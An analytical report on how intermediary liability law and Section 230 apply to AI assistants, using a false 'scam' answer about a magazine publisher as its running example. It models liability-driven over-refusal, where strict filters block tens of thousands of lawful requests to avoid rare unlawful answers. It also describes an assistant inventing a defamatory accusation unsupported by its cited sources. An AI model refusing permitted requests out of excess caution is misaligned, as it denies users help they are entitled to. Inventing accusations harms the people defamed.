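# Conduit or Speaker: How Legal Liability Models Shape What AI Assistants Refuse, Filter and Say

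## The legal roles a developer could be given, and the parts of an assistant it can change

Intermediary liability law determines when a business is legally responsible for someone else's words. It developed around telephone exchanges, bookshops and newspapers, and courts must now decide how it applies to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that compose a reply to whatever a user types. Whether an assistant's maker is liable for a false or harmful reply depends largely on which of those older businesses a judge thinks the maker resembles. A maker that expects to be held liable has reason to build the assistant differently.

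Suppose someone is about to subscribe to a magazine and asks an assistant whether the publisher is a scam. The assistant answers yes, says the company is known for dubious business practices, and lists some web pages underneath. The accusation is false, and none of the pages contains it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the real dispute behind this example, in which a Munich court in May 2026 held Google directly liable for an answer of this kind.

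### The path of one answer

The user supplied the question, including the company's name and the idea of a scam, though users don't always come up with their questions on their own. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam", according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The question reaches the model along with text that other people wrote earlier. Some of that text may come from the developer, which trains the model, and some from the deployer, which offers the assistant to the public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own system messages above the deployer's instructions, and those above the user's. In the scam example, the deployer might have written "give short, direct answers" without having the publisher in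 mind, but that instruction may well make a flat "yes" more likely.

Next the assistant runs a web search and adds passages from pages that strangers wrote. OpenAI's default is for the model to treat such passages as information, not instructions. One might be a forum complaint about a different firm with a similar name, and another might be a consumer group's general warning about subscription traps, and both could be accurate.

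The model then uses its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training, to turn all of this into a reply. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) explains that developers train such a model on a large body of internet text to predict the next plausible word, and that many then tune it with human feedback. Here the model attaches the complaint to the wrong company. The developer chose the training data and the tuning, but no employee wrote the sentence, and it probably doesn't appear in the data either.

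The last part is the output filter, a separate program that can block or change text before the user sees it. The developer and the deployer may each run one. A filter built to catch threats or sexual material would let through a calmly worded accusation against a magazine publisher, and the user would be the first person to read it.

### Five older roles

Common-law courts classified people who spread a defamatory statement (a false one that damages someone's reputation) by how involved they were with it. Product law developed separately, to cover products that injure people.

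| Role | Plain example | When it becomes liable |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Telephone company | Almost never for what callers say; a claimant would have to show something like bad faith |
| Distributor | Bookseller | When it knows, or has reason to know, that the work is defamatory |
| Publisher | Newspaper | As if it had written the statement itself; once without any fault, now on at least negligence |
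| Speaker | Author of an article | For its own words, on at least negligence |
| Manufacturer | Carmaker | When a defect or careless design causes injury, even if it knew nothing of the particular car |

In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals took the reasoning for the conduit rule from an earlier case, in which someone had recorded a scurrilous message and invited the public to dial in and listen. The telephone company was not a publisher, because it had not helped to prepare the message, exercised any discretion or control over its communication, or assumed responsibility for it. Even as a publisher, it would have had a qualified privilege, a defence that fails only on proof of malice or bad faith.

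Booksellers get their protection for a more practical reason. In 1959 the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished a bookseller for possessing an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for a course on internet law, reproduces the argument that a seller who is liable for every book will stock only the books he has inspected, and the public will lose access to the rest.

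Sources differ on when a publisher is liable for defamation. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, for the rule that a publisher could be strictly liable, meaning liable even without knowing that the statement was defamatory. The course readings quote a section of the same Restatement that requires fault "amounting at least to negligence". Strict liability is the older rule. Under it, no amount of care would excuse an AI developer for the false answer about the magazine publisher, while under a negligence rule the developer's liability would depend on what care it took.

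A claim against a manufacturer challenges a product's design, and it can succeed even if no one said anything false. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230* gives the example of *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a negligent product design claim over Snapchat's "speed filter" to proceed.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and the price of moderating

Two cases from the 1990s show how much a service's liability can depend on which of two neighbouring roles a court assigns it. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned an online newsletter, *Rumorville*, that had described a rival as a "new start-up scam". CompuServe, an early online service, carried the newsletter in one of its more than 150 forums. It had hired an outside company to run the forum, and that company had a contract with the newsletter's publisher, which uploaded each issue straight to subscribers. CompuServe had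 no chance to read the issues first, and maintained that it had received no complaint. The federal court likened the service to a library and asked whether CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. It found no evidence that CompuServe did, and ruled in its favour.

This result was good for CompuServe, but it created an odd incentive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a service is better off knowing as little as possible about what it carries if it can be held liable only when it knows.

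In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm sued Prodigy after an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the firm of "major criminal fraud". Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, and it issued content guidelines, ran software that screened every post for offensive language, and engaged "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. It told the New York Supreme Court that it could not read all of the 60,000 new messages it received each day. The judge still held that Prodigy was a publisher, because it had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control, and greater liability came with that control.

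Under the two rulings, the service that moderated its boards was worse off. Prodigy faced a publisher's liability for whatever its screeners missed, whereas CompuServe, which had not screened its content, faced liability only for what it knew or should have known. The Prodigy judge anticipated this objection and thought customers would pay enough for a moderated service to cover the added risk, but he cited no evidence that they would.

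It is doubtful that the ruling would have had much influence on later cases. The New York Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court. RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to have the ruling overturned. Four years later, in *Lunney*, the state's highest court refused to treat Prodigy as the publisher of messages that an impostor had posted in a teenager's name. It reasoned that removing vulgarities from some messages did not change the company's passive role in millions of others. New York's courts might therefore have undone *Stratton Oakmont* on their own, but Congress had already passed Section 230 in 1996, in large part for that purpose. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information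 that someone else has provided.

### Why a generated sentence fits none of the roles neatly

An AI developer looks rather like Prodigy, because it writes rules of conduct and may run screening software over more text than any staff could read. But Prodigy's software screened messages that other people had already written, and all of the older roles assume that a human wrote the words.

The telephone company escaped liability because it had no part in preparing the message. A developer's model prepares the whole message, which seems to rule out treating the developer as a conduit in the scam example. A bookseller could in principle open the finished books on his shelf, but the accusation against the magazine publisher did not exist until the user asked, so the developer could not have known about it beforehand. After a complaint, the developer knows of one bad answer, but the next person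 to ask will get a newly composed one, perhaps in different words.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, prefer to compare Google to a newspaper. They argue that its AI summaries rewrite what other people have published, which takes the same kind of editorial discretion as writing a newspaper article. They are right that rewriting goes beyond relaying. But the comparison is weaker where liability is concerned, because newspapers were held liable on the grounds that an editor chooses what to print, and nobody at Google chooses the individual sentences in a summary.

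Treating the developer as the speaker raises a similar difficulty. A court deciding whether an author was negligent can look at what the author checked before writing. The developer checked nothing about the magazine publisher and could have taken care only in building and testing the system, which makes it look more like a manufacturer. But the answer did harm because a reader understood and believed it, which is different from how a product such as a brake injures people when it fails.

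Cistulli leaves open whether generated output is the user's speech, the platform's creation or something new, and probably no single answer fits all output. An assistant that translates a user's own letter acts much like a conduit. One that quotes a web page word for word is closer to a bookseller, or to a search engine, which Ryan contrasts with generative models because search engines retrieve and display what third parties wrote. The false "yes" is hard to attribute to anyone but the company running the system, because the user only asked a question and the cited pages do not support the reply.

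### Refusal, output filter and alignment target

A developer that wants fewer answers like this one can change the assistant in three main ways.

A developer can train or instruct the model to refuse, which means declining all or part of a request. Asked about the magazine publisher, the model might say that it does not judge whether named businesses are honest. This prevents the libel, but it also withholds a warning from the user whose publisher really is a fraud. A model that refuses part of a request can still help with the rest. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its specification to "safe completion", which in practice means giving as much help as the model safely can (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

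The developer can also tighten the output filter, a separate program that engineers can change without retraining the model. A filter might block any reply that puts a company's name next to a word such as "scam" or "fraud". It would block true accusations as well as false ones, because it can't distinguish them by their wording.

Changing the alignment target, the behaviour that the developer wants training to produce, is the slowest and most far-reaching change. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, last updated in August 2026, is a published example. Much of it ranks rules by what can override them. No deployer or user can override the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions and cover such things as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law. The next rank contains rules that OpenAI can vary through system messages, followed by defaults that deployers or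 users may change. The lowest rank contains "guidelines" on matters such as tone, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

Several parts of this document bear on the scam answer. One of the three goals OpenAI gives in it is to keep the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The document lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person under "execution errors", and expressing uncertainty is one of the remedies it gives. The August 2026 update clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a question already contains the word "scam". An assistant that followed the document would presumably report what the pages say, name the firm that the forum complaint concerned, and admit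 that it had found nothing against the magazine publisher.

It is less clear how well the target protects the company that publishes it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which explicit instructions can override, rather than as hard rules. It also warns against reading the document as a description of present behaviour, because the text usually aims up to three months ahead of the models, training can fall short, and the document covers only the model, leaving monitoring and other layers of the product to separate policies. Staff from many departments, including legal, comment on drafts. A claimant's lawyer could use such a document to show that the developer had foreseen this kind of error, though the developer's lawyer could cite the same passage as evidence of care.

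### Developer and deployer

For ChatGPT and for Google's search summaries, the company that trains the model also deploys it. Often, though, one company trains the model and another deploys it. The term "developer" can be confusing here, because in the *Model Spec* it means a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's model, which this report calls a deployer.

The better-known chatbot case about a deployer concerns Air Canada, whose website assistant promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. Schneier and Sanders recount that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but that this defence failed in 2024 and the airline was held responsible for the chatbot just as it was for the rest of its website. The case settles little about the liability of the firm that developed the model, and the two firms control different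 things. A deployer writes its own instructions, picks the sources that the assistant searches and can add a filter. It generally cannot rewrite the developer's alignment target, and OpenAI says that its customers may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted. If the magazine publisher sued a consumer-advice site over the false answer, the site might be unable to say which instructions had produced it.

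Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shift control from the developer to the deployer. OpenAI released two in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. Once a deployer has its own copy, the developer does not see the answers, cannot filter them, and cannot stop the deployer from training the refusals away.

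## How a liability rule moves the point at which an assistant refuses

A developer has to decide in advance whether its assistant will answer questions like the one about the magazine publisher. The user would be pleased with an answer and annoyed by a refusal, but refusing avoids the risk of libel. A little algebra shows how the law affects this choice.

### The refusal threshold

Let *b* be what the developer gains when the assistant answers, such as a fee or advertising revenue. A refusal costs the developer *r*, because a user who gets no help may go elsewhere. An answer is unlawful with probability *p*. Many unlawful answers cost the developer nothing, because the victim never hears of them or never sues, so let *q* be the probability that an unlawful answer leads to a successful claim. A successful claim costs the developer *L*.

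On average, answering is worth *b* − *pqL* to the developer and refusing is worth −*r*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

*b* + *r* > *pqL*

and the two choices are equally good at

*p\** = (*b* + *r*) / (*qL*).

This *p\** is the refusal threshold. The developer answers requests that carry a lower risk and refuses the others.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *b* be 1 cent, *r* 4 cents, *q* 1 in 1,000 and *L* $100,000. An unlawful answer then costs the developer $100 on average, and the threshold is $0.05 divided by $100, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that an answer to a request for a bread recipe is unlawful is far below that. For a question about whether a small, named company is a scam, the chance might be 1 in 500, so the developer would refuse it, although 499 out of 500 such answers would be lawful.

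*An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) applies similar reasoning to platforms that host users' posts. In the model, a platform knows only how likely each post is to be harmful. If it must pay for all the harm caused by the posts it hosts, it hosts a post only when the revenue from it is at least the probability of harm times the size of the harm. This is the same threshold with *q* set to 1 and no separate cost of refusing.

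### What each rule changes

The table applies the invented numbers to several liability rules. The last column shows the result for the scam question, which has a risk of 1 in 500.

| Rule | Term that changes | Refusal threshold | Scam question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | None: *q* stays at 1 in 1,000 however careful the developer was | 1 in 2,000 | Refused |
| Immunity | *q* falls to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | Answered |
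| Notice-based liability, before a complaint | *q* falls to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | Answered |
| Notice-based liability, after a complaint | *q* rises to 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 | Refused |
| Negligence, with proper care taken | *q* falls to 1 in 5,000, since courts make mistakes | 1 in 400 | Answered |
| Strict liability plus a duty to serve | *r* rises to 99 cents | 1 in 100 | Answered |

Immunity lowers *q* but may not bring it to zero, because the statute may have exceptions or a court may find that it doesn't apply. If *q* did reach zero, the developer would have no legal reason to refuse anything, though it might still refuse for commercial reasons. Grimmelmann and Zhang find that an immune platform may keep too many posts because it ignores the harm they do to outsiders, but may also remove valuable posts that lose it money because it ignores much of the good they do.

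Under notice-based liability, a single complaint can make even an almost certainly lawful answer too risky for the developer to repeat, as the table shows. Wu (2011) warns in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that a host in this position may remove whatever anyone complains about without looking closely at the complaint, which would allow a company to get rid of true criticism by objecting to it.

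Notice also works differently for an assistant than for a host. Jiawei Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues against requiring a notice system for chatbots. He says copyright notices work because the infringing copy is public and the complaint can rest on fairly objective evidence, whereas chatbot answers are private and people disagree about what makes one unacceptable. He adds that acting on complaints would mean endless work on datasets and retraining. That objection seems overstated for a complaint like the magazine publisher's, which a developer could resolve, if crudely, by adding one company's name to its output filter.

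A duty to serve changes the other side of the inequality. If a regulator can fine a developer for turning away lawful requests, the developer will accept more risk to avoid refusing them. Common carriers have also usually had limited liability, which would lower *L* and raise the threshold further.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, *q* depends on whether the developer took enough care. The best-known test comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, and is called the Hand formula after the judge, Learned Hand. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden, *B*, was less than the probability of injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the injury, *L*. Hand's *P* and *L* describe the injury itself, whether or not anyone sues over it. Jiawei Zhang recommends the marginal version for chatbots, which compares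 the burden of one more precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

Suppose a program that compares accusations with their cited sources costs $300,000 a year and prevents ten false accusations, each of which would do $50,000 of harm. It prevents $500,000 of harm, so a developer that goes without it is negligent. A second program costs another $300,000 but would catch only two more false accusations, preventing $100,000 of harm, so a developer that goes without that one is not negligent.

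A strictly liable developer would make the same two choices if it had to pay for all the harm. It would buy the first program to save $500,000 in damages and skip the second, because paying $100,000 in damages would cost less than the program. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept this standard result for platforms, provided that courts set damages and the standard of care correctly.

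The two rules differ in who pays for the harm that remains. The careful developer owes nothing for the last two accusations under negligence, but owes $100,000 under strict liability. It can avoid paying by refusing to discuss the honesty of named companies at all. So the rules can lead to the same spending on accuracy but different amounts of refusal.

Whether the extra refusal is a fault depends on what liability is for. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, prefer strict liability for platforms because a business that pays for all the harm it causes will also operate at a more efficient scale. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, rejects that goal for internet service providers. He thinks liability is meant to stop users' misconduct and shouldn't make providers reduce service because of harm they could not have prevented. His argument assumes that someone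 else is the primary wrongdoer, which is doubtful when the assistant has invented an accusation.

Under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out what precautions were available and what they would have cost. Hamdani notes that businesses usually know this better than judges do, and Spier and Van Loo add that protective technology changes quickly. But Spier and Van Loo also expect strict liability to bring many more lawsuits, since a victim would have reason to sue even a careful company. Negligence would produce fewer but longer cases. They favor a fault-based rule for ordinary situations, in which reasonable care prevents the harm.

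Spier and Van Loo also want courts to ask what a company was technically and financially able to prevent, rather than whether it edited its content, which is what courts asked in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases.

Negligence is attractive for refusals because a court can count lost answers as part of the burden, *B*. A filter that costs little to run but blocks thousands of harmless requests has a large *B*, and a court could decide that a reasonable developer would leave it off. Hamdani considers negligence for a similar reason, which is that it lets the court decide how much monitoring is worthwhile. But the court could easily undercount the loss to people who didn't get answers, because they will be absent from a case brought by an injured claimant.

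Developers may also find it hard to predict what a court will require. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether negligence should be reduced to comparing *P* × *L* with *B*, and that claimants may struggle to show that a developer could have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. The difficulty of proving foreseeability lowers *q* for now, but the legal uncertainty could still lead a cautious developer to make its assistant refuse more than the law requires.

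### The cost of winning

The analysis so far has counted only what the developer pays when it loses a lawsuit, but it also pays lawyers when it wins. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this cost into account when it considered how far Section 230 reaches. Wu lists the expense of defending even a meritless suit among the reasons intermediaries remove lawful speech.

Let *s* be the probability that an answer leads to a lawsuit of any kind, good or bad, and *D* the cost of defending it. The developer now answers only when

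*b* + *r* > *pqL* + *sD*

and the threshold falls to (*b* + *r* − *sD*) / (*qL*). Say a defence costs $50,000 and one answer in two million draws a suit. That adds 2.5 cents to the cost of every answer, which is half of the 5 cents at stake, so the threshold drops from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000.

If one answer in a million draws a suit, *sD* equals the full 5 cents and the threshold is zero. The developer would then refuse even when certain the answer was lawful. This could happen with questions about a rich person known to sue critics. Greater accuracy would help only to the extent that it discouraged lawsuits. A rule that lets courts dismiss bad claims early would help more, because it reduces *D*.

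### Two filters

A developer can't estimate *p* very precisely for each request. In practice it might choose between filters, and every filter makes two kinds of mistake.

Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 would produce unlawful answers and 999,000 lawful ones. These numbers are illustrative as well.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unlawful answers caught | 95% | 99% |
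| Share of lawful requests blocked | 2% | 8% |
| Unlawful answers caught | 950 | 990 |
| Unlawful answers missed | 50 | 10 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 19,980 | 79,920 |

Lawful requests outnumber unlawful ones by 999 to 1, so even the looser filter blocks about 21 lawful requests for every unlawful answer it catches, although both filters look accurate. The stricter filter catches 40 more unlawful answers but blocks 59,940 more lawful requests, or about 1,500 for each additional catch.

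A developer that loses 5 cents per refusal gives up about $3,000 by switching to the stricter filter, or about $75 for each of the 40 catches. Switching therefore saves money if a missed unlawful answer costs the developer more than $75 on average. In the strict liability example, a miss costs $100, so the developer switches, losing $3,000 in business to avoid $4,000 in expected damages.

With immunity, a miss costs $1 on average. The stricter filter would save $40 at the same cost of $3,000. Even the looser filter isn't quite worth having on legal grounds, since it would prevent $950 in expected damages but lose about $1,050 in business.

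The $75 figure agrees with the threshold formula. About 1 in 1,500 of the extra requests that the stricter filter blocks would have led to an unlawful answer. At $75 per unlawful answer, the formula also gives a refusal threshold of 1 in 1,500.

### Collateral censorship

This calculation leaves out what the 59,940 lawful answers were worth to anyone besides the developer. Legal scholars call the result collateral censorship. Wu, drawing on a 1999 article by Jack Balkin, defines it as a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Some of the suppressed speech is lawful and useful. In Wu's example, the operator of a financial message board fears libel suits and excludes every allegation of corporate wrongdoing, including the true ones.

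All liability for speech makes people more cautious, and Wu does not think this alone justifies special protection for intermediaries. He worries that an intermediary will suppress more than the original speaker would have. People post criticism to build a reputation, get revenge, warn others or express themselves, and the host gets none of those benefits. The host may earn advertising revenue from users' posts as a whole, but it loses almost nothing by deleting one. It also knows less about the facts than the person who wrote the post, and has less time to check them.

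Hamdani shows the effect with a website full of photographs, some of which infringe copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, one in ten is infringing, and each infringement causes 1,000 in harm. Two screening technologies are available, and each costs 20 per photograph. One catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones, while the other catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. An owner who hosts her own site and pays for infringement chooses the first, because it leaves her with 120 per photograph instead of 110.

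Now suppose that a hosting company charges the owner a flat fee and bears the liability. It earns nothing extra for each photograph it keeps, so it compares only its costs, which are 70 with the first technology and 60 with the second, and picks the second. The harm, the available technologies and the legal rule are the same as before, and only the decision-maker has changed.

The assistant example works the same way. Assume that a lawful answer is worth 50 cents in total, of which the developer captures 5, and that an unlawful answer does $100 of harm on average. The stricter filter then prevents $4,000 of harm but blocks lawful answers worth about $30,000. It would benefit society only if the average harm exceeded roughly $750, but the developer adopts it once its average liability exceeds $75. Grimmelmann and Zhang prove that, in their model, strict liability always makes a platform remove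 too much, because the platform always captures less than the full value of what it hosts.

Lower damages are one possible remedy. The $100,000 award in the example is far higher than the $100 of average harm because only 1 unlawful answer in 1,000 leads to a successful claim, and economists would multiply the penalty to make up for the wrongs that go unpunished. A court could also reduce the award to account for the value that the developer doesn't capture. Cutting it to $10,000 would raise the threshold to 1 in 200, the same threshold that someone who counted the full 50 cents would set. Spier and Van Loo similarly suggest that damages should account for wider social benefits as well as the victims' losses.

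Courts would have trouble finding the right discount. Hamdani also points out that scaled-down penalties work only if the provider loses something with each item it removes, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of every sale. If *b* + *r* is zero, the developer refuses whenever there is any risk, however small the damages are.

### Is a developer in the same position as a host?

Wu, Hamdani, and Grimmelmann and Zhang all wrote about companies that carry other people's material, but a developer's assistant writes its own answers. Defenders of liability can give two reasons why this difference should make over-refusal less of a worry.

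One difference is that a developer sells answers. A host can delete one post without most readers noticing, but when an assistant refuses, the customer notices. This should make *r* larger for a developer than for a host. How much larger depends on how the developer charges. If customers pay for each request, the developer is much like the auction site. If they pay a flat monthly fee, a single refusal loses no revenue, and the developer is more like Hamdani's hosting company until refusals become frequent enough for people to cancel.

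The other reason is that a developer can improve the answer. A host that finds a libellous sentence in a user's post normally removes the post. An assistant can drop the sentence and keep the rest, or look for a source before making the accusation. Better accuracy lowers *p*, so more requests fall below the threshold even if the threshold doesn't move.

In Grimmelmann and Zhang's model, the platform can similarly pay to find out whether a post is harmful. Suppose a check costs the developer 2 cents per request, is always right, and leads to a refusal if it finds a problem. With the earlier numbers under strict liability, the check is worth buying when the risk is between about 1 in 5,000 and 60%. At lower risks the expected damages are less than 2 cents, and at higher risks too few answers would pass to cover the cost of checking. The scam question's risk is 1 in 500, so the developer would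 run the check and answer nearly every time.

That is a large improvement on refusing everything above 1 in 2,000, but it relies on a cheap and perfect check. Software can look for an accusation in a cited page fairly easily, but finding out whether a company is dishonest could take an investigator weeks. The developer will also underspend on checking for the same reason it refuses too much. A developer earning 5 cents per answer would not buy a 6-cent check, even though the answer is worth 50 cents to everyone together.

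Wu offers some support for treating developers differently. He argues that a company with the incentives of an original speaker should face a speaker's liability, and that courts interpreting Section 230 have paid too much attention to who created the content. No other speaker wrote the accusation against the magazine publisher, so a developer's refusal would not silence anyone the way deleting a post does. But the developer lacks the motives that lead real speakers to take legal risks, since it has no grievance against the publisher, no first-hand knowledge of it and no particular wish to warn the public. The developer's ability to improve answers is therefore a better reply to the worry about collateral censorship than its profit from them.

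### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the costs of lawsuits, but a bad answer can also cost a developer money by damaging its reputation, even if the developer has complete immunity. Spier and Van Loo argue that reputation deters harm best when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they can leave or pay more for a safer service. It works badly for people they call involuntary bystanders, who suffer harm whether or not they use the product. The magazine publisher is a bystander of this kind, since its readers might never learn that the accusation was false and it cannot punish Google by cancelling an account. Jiawei Zhang would have chatbot companies warn users that answers may be misleading and would leave users with much of the remaining risk, but a warning does little for a third party whom the answer defames.

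Competition can raise *r*, since people tired of refusals may switch to a competitor. Jiawei Zhang considers the chatbot market competitive enough for that, though he expects it to become more concentrated. Hamdani accepts the basic point for internet providers but doubts that competition removes the problem, partly because customers and providers cannot easily bargain over each item. A developer may also respond to liability in other ways. *The Economics of Platform Liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2021) discusses its effects on prices, terms, business models and investment, all of which the formula holds fixed.

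Insurance and limited assets complicate *L*. The formula assumes that a developer treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000 as a cost of $100. A small firm that such a loss would ruin may be much more cautious, unless it can buy insurance. An insured firm would still have a reason to be careful if its premium depended on how well its filters performed, but a flat premium would weaken that reason. A firm with almost no assets may take too little care, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

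*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim recover the whole award from any one of them. The paper argues that this would encourage AI companies to invest more in alignment and insurance. It concedes that the cost might slow innovation at smaller developers and deployers.

Finally, a user whose request is refused can take it to a less careful product. Ford (2018) models copyright liability and finds that a greater risk of liability can split a market in two, with one platform offering only legitimate, high-value content and another mixing illegitimate content with low-value material. Ford considers the split helpful because it should make copyright easier to enforce, but it may be less helpful with assistants. If the 59,940 extra lawful requests that were refused all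 went to a less accurate assistant, most would still get a lawful answer, so the stricter filter would do less damage than it appears to. But if that assistant gave unlawful answers to just 1 in 1,000 of them, it would produce about 60 unlawful answers, more than the 40 that the stricter filter prevented.

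## Section 230 and whether a model's answer is someone else's information

With the invented figures above, the assistant answers the scam question under immunity but refuses under strict liability. In the United States, that immunity would have to come from Section 230. The statute protects an online service only from liability for information provided by someone else, so a developer that wants its protection has to argue that the model's answer legally counts as another person's information.

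### What the statute says

Subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* forbids treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider". A court can consider those phrases in order.

An interactive computer service is, roughly, a service, system or software provider that gives many users access to a server. ChatGPT easily fits this definition. The definition, written in 1996, also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is a fair description of what an assistant does. An open-weight model running on one person's laptop may not fit, because there is no server that many people share.

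The claim must also treat the service as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim does so by its nature, but a claim over a dangerous product feature may not. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) repeats that court's usual test, which looks at the legal duty behind the claim. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty would force the company to monitor third-party posts to avoid liability.

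Most of the argument about AI concerns the phrase "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", the same sentence can have more than one provider, and a service that is one of them cannot escape liability by pointing to another.

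Subsection (c)(2) protects filtering. A service is not liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material that it considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". That wording is not limited to other people's material. A developer whose output filter blocks one of its own model's answers could therefore rely on (c)(2) if a user sued over the block, even if (c)(1) did not protect it. Whether (c)(2) covers a learned refusal is less clear, because a model that declines to answer never produces any material to restrict. Subsection (c)(2) would not help against the magazine publisher, whose complaint is about an answer that the filter let through.

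Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking. It overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it, including most defamation and negligence law when a claimant uses that law against a host.

### *Zeran* and the complaint that changes nothing

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a message on an America Online bulletin board advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to ask for "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

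Zeran argued that Section 230(c)(1) mentions publishers but not distributors, so AOL should be liable as a distributor, like a bookseller who knows what a book contains. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher in defamation law. A service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message, which is a publisher's decision.

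He also thought notice-based liability would defeat the statute's purpose. AOL would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it could be liable for leaving a message up but never for taking one down, it would have reason to remove whatever anyone objected to. It would also have reason to stop screening its own boards, because screening would bring more bad messages to its attention.

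If (c)(1) covered an assistant's answers, then under *Zeran* the magazine publisher could send Google proof every week that the accusation was false, and Google could leave the answer unchanged without becoming liable. Wilkinson stressed that the person who posted a defamatory message would still be answerable for it. That did little for Zeran, since nobody had identified the person, but the law did hold someone responsible, whereas nobody would be legally responsible for the accusation against the magazine publisher.

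### *Roommates.com* and material contribution

The leading case on "creation or development" concerned Roommates.com, a website that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. It also gave them an empty box for "Additional Comments". Fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site broke housing discrimination laws.

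In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Kozinski, writing for a majority of an enlarged Ninth Circuit panel, held that Section 230 did not protect the site from liability for its questions, the profiles it built from the compulsory answers, or the search system that used those answers to hide listings. The site was still protected for its comment box, where some subscribers had typed plainly discriminatory demands, because it had not told them what to write.

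To keep the word "development" from covering everything a website does, the majority read it to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". A search engine that someone uses to look for a "white roommate" is a neutral tool and does not contribute to any unlawfulness. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message, or trims it for length, keeps his protection. But if the message says that a named person did not steal some artwork and the editor deletes the "not", he loses his protection because he has created the libel.

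Kozinski wanted courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites wouldn't face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawyers claiming that some feature had encouraged a user's wrongdoing. Judge McKeown, dissenting in part with two colleagues, thought the majority had already made that outcome more likely. She regarded sorting and searching other people's content as the core of what Congress meant to protect, and objected that the new test gave services no bright lines.

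### Four kinds of answer

An assistant can produce very different kinds of text, and the test has to apply to each answer, or even each sentence, separately.

An assistant has the best claim to protection when it quotes verbatim. If a web page calls the magazine publisher a scam and the assistant copies the sentence and links to the page, the page's author supplied the accusation. The assistant could still lose protection if it left out the next sentence, in which the author retracts the accusation, because that would work much like deleting "not". It could also lose protection by quoting the forum complaint about the firm with a similar name. The forum user would have written every quoted word, but the assistant would have supplied the false claim that they were about the magazine publisher. Kozinski's opinion also treats an editor as a developer if he publishes material that he doesn't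 believe the writer offered for posting online. That should not be a problem for a public web page, but it might be for a private email that ended up in the training data and that the assistant reproduced word for word.

Whether Section 230 protects a search summary depends largely on where the falsehood came from. If the summary only shortens a false accusation found on a page, it resembles an edit for length, and *Roommates.com* suggests that it should keep its protection. The summary has created the accusation if no cited page contains it, as in the Munich case.

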